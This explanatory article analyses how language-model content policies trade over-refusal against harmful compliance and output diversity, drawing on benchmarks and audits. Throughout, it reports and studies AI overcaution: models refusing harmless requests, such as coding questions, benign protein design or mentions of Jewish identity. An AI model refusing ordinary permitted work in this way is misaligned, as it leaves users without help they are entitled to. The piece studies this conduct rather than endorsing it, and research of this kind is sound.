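# Over-refusal, harmful output and output diversity: the trade-offs in language model content policies

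## The three aims and how each is measured

A content policy is a developer's set of rules on what its language model may produce, for whom and in how much detail. A developer with such a policy usually wants the model to answer harmless requests, withhold harmful content and keep giving varied answers. For example, a crime writer might ask a chatbot for ten different scenes in which one character poisons another, under a policy that allows murder in fiction. The model fails the first aim if it declines, and the second if any scene contains a dose, a source and a preparation method that would work in reality. It fails the third if all ten scenes feature a jealous wife, a dinner party and a glass of red wine.

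### How a model comes to follow a policy

Training starts without a content policy. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text containing trillions of them. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the crime writer's request, it might write a scene or more requests from other crime writers.

Everything after that is post-training. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond to a request instead of continuing it. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to do this. One trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and uses its scores to train the language model. The other, direct preference optimisation,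 trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the content policy. The examples include harmful requests answered with a refusal (a response that declines all or part of a request), and the comparisons favour answers that follow the policy. Labs often mix these stages.

The deployed product may add safety classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them. According to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is called fallback. Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic wrote that those for the later Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". Since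 a refusal may have come from either the model or a classifier, a careful evaluator logs the two separately.

### Two error rates

Sort requests into harmless and harmful, and replies into answers and refusals, and there are two ways to go wrong:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Correct | Over-refusal |
| **Harmful request** | Harmful compliance | Correct |

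The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that receive content the policy forbids. The two rates are calculated over different sets of requests, so neither can be used in place of the other.

We can therefore learn little about a model from a single refusal rate. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave the same harmful prompts to GPT-4 and to Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of them and Llama 2 99.5%, so the two models looked about equally careful. But GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of harmless prompts, while Llama 2 fully refused 38%, which showed that Llama 2 was overcautious in a way the harmful prompts alone could not reveal.

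Folding both rates into one score brings the problem back. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a "wrong rate" for XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones:

wrong rate = (250/450) × share of harmless prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts fully answered

A model that refuses 40% of harmless prompts and never complies with a harmful one scores 22%, the same as a model that refuses no harmless prompts and complies with half of the harmful ones. Almost nobody would consider the two models equivalent. The score counts one needless refusal as equal to one harmful answer, so the weight of each kind of error depends on how many harmless and harmful prompts the test contains.

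The table above also simplifies, because a reply to a harmful request can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, a model asked for a working poison might reply with a vague paragraph about Agatha Christie. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would count such replies as harmful compliance, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately. The paper's harm rate is still a little high, because the harm label also covers replies that only begin to comply or that repeat the request.

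Measures differ in how they score partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues found replies that called killing time at an airport unsafe, then suggested ways to do it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal, as does the wrong rate above. But the *Single Neuron* paper also reports a second measure, from another test set, that counts a partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with five grades, from a direct answer to a shutdown that scolds the user and refuses even safe related requests. Declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative is a mild grade 2 on that scale, whereas XSTest counts a reply that only offers alternatives (such as decorating the piñata instead of smashing it) as a full refusal.

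When a refused request falls back to a substitute model, testers must also choose how to score the substitute's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that some independent testers of Claude Fable 5 blended these answers into its score, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Over-refusal rates from two papers can rarely be compared without first checking all of these choices.

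### Building a test for over-refusal

Ordinary requests make a poor test, because models refuse very few of them. Test builders need prompts that are harmless but look alarming.

For XSTest, an early example, Röttger and colleagues handwrote short English questions of ten types, with 25 prompts for each. One type uses words that also have a dangerous meaning, such as a can of coke. Others use figures of speech, harmless targets (gutting a fish), fictional or sporting settings (building a weapon in Minecraft), definitions, or historical events. Two ask about discrimination with a nonsensical element, and two ask for "private" facts about public bodies or invented characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so XSTest also includes 200 harmful ones, made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes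 "kill a person".

They then read and labelled the replies themselves, because automatic grading easily makes mistakes. A simple search for apologetic openings marked GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with condolences. They also acknowledge that failing the test demonstrates a weakness, but passing it does not show that a model is well calibrated on longer conversations, other languages or subtler requests.

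Many models now pass. Cui and colleagues noted that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the harmless prompts properly, and Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated when screening six production models. OR-Bench was an attempt to get ahead of this by automating the work:

1. An open model with few safety restrictions writes harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
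2. The same model rewrites each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still provoke a refusal.
3. Three other models vote on whether each rewrite is safe. If they flag one, a model without safety moderation answers it, and the prompt still gets in if the voters judge the answer safe.

This yields 80,000 prompts. A "hard" subset of about 1,000 keeps those that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

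Using models to label prompts at scale lets some harmful ones through. When checked against expert labels, the voting models had accepted 16% of the harmful prompts. Few rewrites are harmful, so Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the accepted prompts are. The share could well be higher in the hard subset, because it collects prompts that several models refuse, and those models would also refuse the harmful prompts that slipped through. These correct refusals are then counted as errors. Selecting prompts that models are likely to refuse also inflates the rates. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) picks harmless prompts near the point where a model switches from answering to refusing, and the refusal rates of Llama 2 models rise sharply on these. A 30% over-refusal rate on such a set does not mean that users are refused 30% of the time.

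No method of building a benchmark settles which requests are harmless. A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods is dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. OR-Bench counts it as a request that models should answer, but a stricter policy might not. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over-refusal research, lists the unclear boundary between harmless and harmful requests among the field's open problems.

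### Wording, ideas and viewpoints

Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary across repeated samples from the same prompt. Answers can differ in several ways, including wording and ideas. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to reply to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of replies varies in both wording and ideas, from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" Another varies only in wording, with five ways to say "not much".

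Answers can vary in wording and argument without varying in viewpoint or topic. A model asked fifty times whether a city should ban cars could produce fifty differently worded essays with a good range of arguments, all in favour. It could also produce the same balanced overview fifty times. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety across answers from several views within one answer, and adds that variety is not always desirable. A question with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, should get the same answer every time.

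The oldest measures of output diversity count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n words, and distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. "The butler poisoned the tea" and "A servant laced her drink" contain eight two-word sequences, all different, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum, even though both sentences express the same idea. Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur, so a set of fifty answers looks less varied than a set of three. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same quantity of random draws. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers two at a time, which removes the effect of the number of samples.

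Sentence embeddings get closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, a vector **z**, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For n answers, the usual score is the average over all pairs:

mean similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

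Tevet and Berant tested how well diversity measures detect differences in content. They had people write five replies with different content, then choose one and rephrase it five times. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n classified 67–77% of the sets correctly, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The best embedding measure classified 79–90% correctly, and human ratings 81–95%.

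It is hard to know what counts as a high similarity score when comparing embeddings. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled models 50 times per prompt and found that average similarity typically exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1–0.2 for random pairs of answers. However, the random pairs mostly answered different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline, pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70–0.72. Some excess similarity remains above this baseline, but people also reuse familiar ideas, such as comparing time to a river, so we can't tell how much of the excess is specific to models without human answers to the same prompts.

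A more direct approach is to sort the answers into groups and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) puts two answers in the same group unless a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names counts once. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs does the sorting, and it agreed with people on 79% of held-out pairs. Errors can add up because each new answer is compared with every existing group, and one false match stops it from being counted as new. Other sorting methods can give very different counts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering algorithms on the same 2,150 metaphors about time and got 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters.

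A bare count also ignores how evenly the answers are divided among the groups. If 91 of 100 answers share one idea and the other nine each contain a different idea, the count is ten. Schaeffer and colleagues use an "effective number", which is the exponential of the entropy of the group shares. It is about 1.6 for this set and would be 10 if the ten ideas were equally common.

None of these measures identifies viewpoints. Essays for and against a car ban share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be close together. To measure viewpoint, someone has to label the stance each essay takes.

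Diversity is only useful if the outputs are also good. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random set of sentences can look very diverse. To account for quality, NoveltyBench has a second score that gives each new idea its quality rating, gives repeats zero, and weights later answers less because the user may have stopped reading. With the standard settings, ten copies of one perfect poisoning scene would score about 2.2 out of 10.

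### The Pareto frontier

With several aims, "better" needs a definition. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Distinct ideas in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| Birch | 10% | 5% | 3 |
| Cedar | 12% | 9% | 7 |

Birch beats Cedar on both error rates, so there is no reason to pick Cedar if the last column is ignored. Ash and Birch each beat the other on one rate. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no available alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. Choosing between them depends on how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer, a judgement that cannot be settled by measurement alone.

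Suppose Birch's developer relaxes its refusals and over-refusal drops from 10% to 6%. If harmful compliance rises from 5% to 11%, the developer has moved along the frontier, improving one aim and worsening the other. If harmful compliance stays at 5%, the frontier itself has shifted. This is a Pareto improvement, meaning it improves at least one aim and worsens none. The drop in over-refusal alone doesn't show which change occurred.

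Cedar joins the frontier when all three aims are counted, because it gives by far the most varied answers (last column). The retrained Birch is a Pareto improvement only if it still gives at least three distinct ideas, and a developer who tracks only the error rates would not know whether it does.

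## How strictly refusals and harm trade against each other

A model, or a classifier that screens its requests, can rarely determine with certainty whether a request is harmful. At best it can estimate a probability, and the developer has to choose how high that probability may go before the system refuses. The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one.

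### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_refuse the cost of refusing a harmless request, and C_harm the cost of answering a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, answering has an expected cost of p × C_harm, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_refuse. Refusing is cheaper when

p × C_harm > (1 − p) × C_refuse

Solving for p gives the threshold rule, which is to refuse when

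p > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_harm)

If a harmful answer and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the system should refuse any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad, that threshold drops to 1%, and the system should refuse a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. So a developer can have good reasons to accept a lot of over-refusal.

The threshold should also vary by topic. A cruel limerick does little damage, so a model can reasonably write one even if there is a fair chance that the user will send it to someone. Help with a pathogen could do so much damage that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of misuse justifies a refusal.

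C_harm is harder to estimate than it looks in the formula, because it should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. That harm is small if the same text is on the first page of a web search. A wrong refusal also mostly hurts the user, while a harmful answer often hurts people who never used the model.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Harmful requests are usually a small share of the total, which makes even a good filter wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

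| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

About 91% of the blocked requests (9,990 of 10,940) are harmless, although the over-refusal rate is only 1%. Before the filter runs, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999. The filter is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.5. Cutting the over-refusal rate to 0.1% would still leave about half of the blocked requests harmless.

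This filter blocks about 10.5 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it is still worth having if one harmful answer is worse than about 10.5 wrong refusals.

That average is a poor guide to whether the filter should be stricter, though. Suppose a stricter setting catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. It stops 30 more harmful requests and blocks 9,990 more harmless ones, which is 333 wrong refusals for each extra catch. The average over everything the stricter filter blocks is about 20 wrong refusals per catch, so a developer who looks at the average could easily miss the much higher ratio for the added blocks.

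### When the words are the same

Better classifiers reduce both wrong refusals and harmful answers, but only up to a point. If 1,000 people send the same question about common shoplifting methods, and 990 of them are shopkeepers or merely curious while ten are thieves, a classifier that has only the words to go on can't distinguish the thieves from the rest, however much it is trained. Refusing everyone produces 990 wrong refusals, and answering everyone produces ten harmful answers. Refusing half of them at random produces, on average, 495 wrong refusals and five harmful answers.

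For any one message, the minimum achievable loss is the smaller of harmless senders × C_refuse and harmful senders × C_harm. Adding these minimums over all messages gives the minimum for the whole service. The minimum is probably low for everyday requests and much higher for dual-use ones.

There are two ways to get below it. One is to use context beyond the wording of the request, such as the earlier conversation, the operator's description of the product or a verified employer. This splits the 1,000 senders into groups with different probabilities of harm. It works only to the extent that thieves can't fake the context, and any thief can type "I run a small shop".

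The other way to ease this trade-off is to give a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason. If the question is about shoplifting, a reply about which shelves to watch and how staff can spot concealment gives a shopkeeper most of what they need and a thief rather little.

The threshold rule extends to this third option. If C_refuse stays at 1 and C_harm at 99, a limited answer might have a loss of 0.1 when the user is harmless, from missing detail, and 5 when the user is malicious. Its expected loss is then 0.1 × (1 − p) + 5p. This is lower than the expected loss of a full answer once p exceeds about 0.1%, and lower than that of a refusal until p reaches about 15%. With only two options, the system would have switched from answering to refusing at 1%. Safe completions, which help as far as the policy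 allows, are limited answers for this middle range.

### What a refusal costs the user

Some evidence on C_refuse comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of held-out responses. It distinguishes between ethical refusals, technical refusals (for example, "I do not have access to real-time data"), and disclaimers, where the model gives a warning but then attempts the task.

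| Response | Share of responses | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Users disliked ethical refusals far more than technical ones. With controls for both models, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because longer refusals more often include an explanation or an alternative.

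Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence or illegal activity. The tool left 70% of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters rarely preferred the refusal in either group, choosing it 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones.

The votes are hard to use as a measure of C_refuse. They also penalise correct refusals, because someone who asked for something harmful has little reason to reward a refusal. They may exaggerate users' annoyance too, because the user often sees another model's answer to the same prompt beside the refusal. And we can't work out from a win rate how many annoyed users would equal one victim of fraud. But the results suggest that training a model on such votes alone would push it towards answering nearly everything.

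Users can also take a refused request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to estimate a discrete choice model, a statistical model used to infer what people value from the options they pick. It covers whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt and which language model serves them best, given the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more. Their strictness left room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. According to the estimates, requiring every developer to use the same moderation policy could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

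If a refused user gets the same content from a competitor, the refusal prevented little harm and the developer lost a customer. A developer acting alone therefore has a reason to set a higher threshold for refusing than it would want for the industry as a whole. This argument is weaker for the most dangerous requests, because less capable competitors may be unable to help with them.

### The pattern across models

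If the trade-off were strict, models that produce less harmful content would refuse more harmless requests. Early evidence fitted this well. Cui and colleagues compared how often 32 models from eight families, mostly released in 2023 and 2024, refused toxic prompts and safe ones, and concluded that most models "simply trade over-refusal for safety". The Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard safe prompts, while Mistral Large refused about 10% but answered many more toxic prompts than Claude 3 Opus did.

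The 0.89 figure probably overstates the trade-off. The safe prompts came from the hard subset of OR-Bench, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that selecting prompts because models refuse them amplifies the results. More importantly, both axes count refusals, so a model that refuses readily will score high on both, and one that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly gets no credit for safety.

Even then, GPT-4 models were an exception. They refused around 12% of safe prompts, about as few as the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but refused many more toxic ones.

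Two years later, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They audited 21 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on four test sets, including XSTest and the full OR-Bench. Two other language models sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was only −0.032. A trade-off would make this correlation negative, because the second measure is harm rather than refusal.

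Four models illustrate the spread:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Llama on both refusals and harm, and Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both. Llama and DeepSeek, however, look like opposite ends of a trade-off between the two.

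Al Hasan and Biswas's description "nearly uncorrelated" is too strong, because Airavata has a large effect on the headline result. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.38. Even with Airavata included, a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.32. These figures suggest a modest trade-off, although about twenty models are too few to be confident of that either.

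On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers to the 655 toxic ones. Only Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 32B refused fewer harmless prompts, and they gave harmful answers to 14% and 16% of the toxic ones. Mistral did better than DeepSeek on both measures, so Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B make up the whole Pareto frontier. But OR-Bench's toxic prompts mostly ask for harmful things openly, while people who want harmful content often disguise the request. A frontier this close to zero on both errors suggests that the test is easy and that the models are good.

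The correlation also depends on an unreliable measure of harm. Ratings from the two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The ratings differed mostly on replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Random errors of this kind pull a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be stronger than the one reported in the audit.

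A human check doesn't settle which judge to trust. One author reviewed 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those figures can't both be right, because the author's label could match only one judge on each response, so the two counts should total no more than 50.

Al Hasan and Biswas also broke down the results by demographic group, using a large set of toxic and benign statements about 13 groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the response might seem discriminatory.

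They also report that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. The published figures clearly support this only for Airavata, which complied with 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. DeepSeek-R1 7B showed the reverse, complying with 0.05% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 0.59% of those about Jewish people.

Newer evidence has not settled the dispute. *SSP-Bench* (September 2026), which generates new prompts automatically, found a Spearman correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. This is close to the early OR-Bench result and, like that result, reflects how often models refuse harmful prompts. Model rankings on its over-refusal test bore almost no relation to those on XSTest, so a model's apparent position on the trade-off depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

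### A test with matched biology prompts

Most over-refusal tests compare harmless prompts with harmful ones that differ in topic, length and style. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) removed much of this variation in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, in which the task stays nearly the same and only the target changes. One set, for example, is about how to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* bacteria (dual-use). They ran each prompt five times on 19 models. A separate set of 15 prompts contains explicit requests for help making something more harmful, which any careful model should refuse.

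Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which adds models released since, lists nine that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. Six of the nine show the range:

| Model | Clearly dangerous prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% |
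| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95% | 91% |

The floor described earlier can't explain these differences. The benign and dual-use prompts differ in wording because each names its target, and a model that knows biology can tell a human protein from a bacterial toxin, as Grok evidently could. At the other extreme, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost no benign prompts but also refused only one in 75 attempts at the clearly dangerous ones.

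Whether refusing a benign prompt is a mistake depends on the policy. The four Claude models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting protein structures but 84% of those about designing enzymes. The researchers think the difference reflects a deliberate policy based on how directly someone could apply the output. Nearly all of these refusals probably came from a filter around the models, not the models themselves. If Anthropic's policy rules out most enzyme design for ordinary users, refusing it is not over-refusal by Anthropic's standard, but it hinders a biologist working on a cancer drug as much as a mistaken refusal would.

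The dual-use column is even harder to judge, because a protein that binds to a toxin could well be the start of a treatment. A refusal rate of 100% is therefore not obviously better than Gemini's 17%. Gemini also held back more than its refusal rate shows, since 64% of its replies to dual-use prompts were partial answers that left out substantive elements. *BioTIER* (2026), a larger biology test with 542 prompts and 52 models, counts partial answers as non-refusals, so it can't distinguish them from full compliance.

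The leaderboard ranks models by Youden's J, the share of clearly dangerous prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok scores 0.97 and Kimi 0.09. J usefully summarises how well a model tells the two apart, but a single score again depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Maximising J minimises the total harm from errors only if answering all the harmful requests would be as bad as refusing all the harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, that makes a harmful answer 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A developer who thinks the ratio is a million to one would care far more about the difference between Gemini's 96% and Grok's 100%, and 15 prompts are too few to measure that difference well.

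### Why one model may still face a trade-off

It is tempting to conclude from a weak correlation that a developer can reduce over-refusal for free. That doesn't follow, because models differ in two ways. They differ in where they set the threshold, and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing models mixes the two. Here are two more invented models, each at two settings:

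| Model and setting | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Elm, lenient | 8% | 20% |
| Elm, strict | 20% | 8% |
| Fir, lenient | 2% | 8% |
| Fir, strict | 8% | 2% |

The trade-off is steep within each model. Making Elm stricter lowers harmful compliance by 12 points and raises over-refusal by 12 points. For Fir, both changes are 6 points. The correlation between the two rates across all four rows is only about −0.05, because Fir is better at recognising harm and this difference between the models hides the trade-off within each of them.

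A weak correlation means that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety and that many models are not on the frontier. Elm's developer can see that both errors could be lower, because Fir has achieved it. But we can't infer from the correlation what Elm would need to match Fir, which might be better training data or a larger model. We can infer even less about how to improve Fir, because no model in the comparison provides an example.

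To find out whether a model can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, we need to change that model and measure both again. Cui and colleagues did this by adding a system prompt that told four models to be safe as well as helpful. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more safe ones, but the increases varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on safe ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. Most of the defences they tested against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) also raised both refusal rates.

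Telling a model to be careful mostly moves its threshold for refusing. Retraining can also improve its ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, and successive releases show both effects. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of hard safe prompts fell from 57% to 13% over three versions, but the last version also refused fewer toxic prompts than before, only 62%. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, over-refusal fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, while harmful compliance went from 0.30% to 0.46%, a change well within the margin of error. Between Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, harmful compliance fell from 4.3% to 0.16% and over-refusal stayed below 1%.

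Cui and colleagues were more pessimistic about the Llama family because newer versions also answered more toxic prompts. But an answer to a toxic prompt isn't necessarily harmful, and the audit suggests that most of Llama's answers weren't.

Model releases change many things at once, so they can't show which part of the training helped. Experiments on training methods are better for that, and some report improvements. For example, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, got a better trade-off by accounting for the harmless cues models learn to associate with refusal.

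Over-refusal can also get worse in a newer version. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of RefusalBench's benign prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Weidener and colleagues call this "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement", because refusals of dual-use and clearly dangerous prompts did not change. However, Opus 4.6 already refused all of those prompts, so the test could not have shown an improvement. The change might have made the system harder to jailbreak, which RefusalBench does not measure. Opus 4.8 later refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused every dual-use prompt, although different judges graded it. The increase in over-refusal with Opus 4.7 is well documented, but testing whether safety also improved would require harmful prompts hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail.

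## Why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests

Safety training on harmful requests paired with refusals also makes a model refuse some harmless requests, even though none of the training examples show this. Researchers have proposed three overlapping explanations and several remedies, most of which reduce over-refusal but have drawbacks.

### How a refusal spreads

The simplest form of safety training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. For each harmful request and its refusal, the process runs as follows:

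1. The model calculates how probable the refusal is as a reply to the request.
2. The training algorithm works out how to adjust each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the refusal more probable. These adjustments follow the gradient.
3. The algorithm makes a small step in that direction and moves on to the next example.

The same weights process every other request. An adjustment that makes "I'm sorry" a likelier reply to "How do I kill my neighbour?" also makes it likelier after "How do I kill a Python process?", because the model handles the two questions in much the same way. The harmful examples can't correct this, since a model that refuses everything fits them perfectly. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests with proper answers. Xue and colleagues write the combined objective as

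loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing. At α = 1, nothing in the training discourages over-refusal.

### Three explanations

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to refusal triggers, which are harmless cues in harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate both phrases with refusal.

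To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from training prompts and keep the rest. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed. The model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before fine-tuning, 71% after fine-tuning with α = 0.2, and 100% with α = 1, where the training included no harmless examples. Rewording the prompts until they only loosely resembled the originals lowered the refusal rate to 45% with α = 0.2. With α = 1 it fell only to 96%, so the wording hardly mattered in that case.

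A request's tone, as well as its topic, may affect whether models refuse it. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that adding emotional expression to harmless requests makes models refuse more of them, which could affect people who ask for help while distressed.

The second explanation comes from Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They use learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's response to another. Roughly,

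change in refusal probability for prompt x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the harmful training prompt and K measures how similar the two prompts are to the model. K is large when the weight adjustments that affect the reply to one prompt also affect the reply to the other. Lu and colleagues calculate it only for the first token (word or word fragment) of the reply, because a reply that starts with "Sorry" rarely turns into help.

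Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The probability of refusal rose together for a toxic prompt about "terminating people I don't like" and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company. It even reached about 10% for a question about hurricanes. In a sample of 25 prompts of each type, K between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes started high and barely changed. This suggests that the model already treated them as similar before safety training, and that the training did little to separate them.

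Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt can cause a lot of over-refusal on harmless prompts that only moderately resemble it. Suppose a harmful prompt and two harmless look-alikes each start with a 1% chance of refusal, and training raises the harmful prompt's chance to 99%. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), this is a move from −4.6 to 4.6. A look-alike whose log-odds move 60% as far ends at 0.9, a 71% chance of refusal. One whose log-odds move 30% as far ends at −1.8, a 14% chance.

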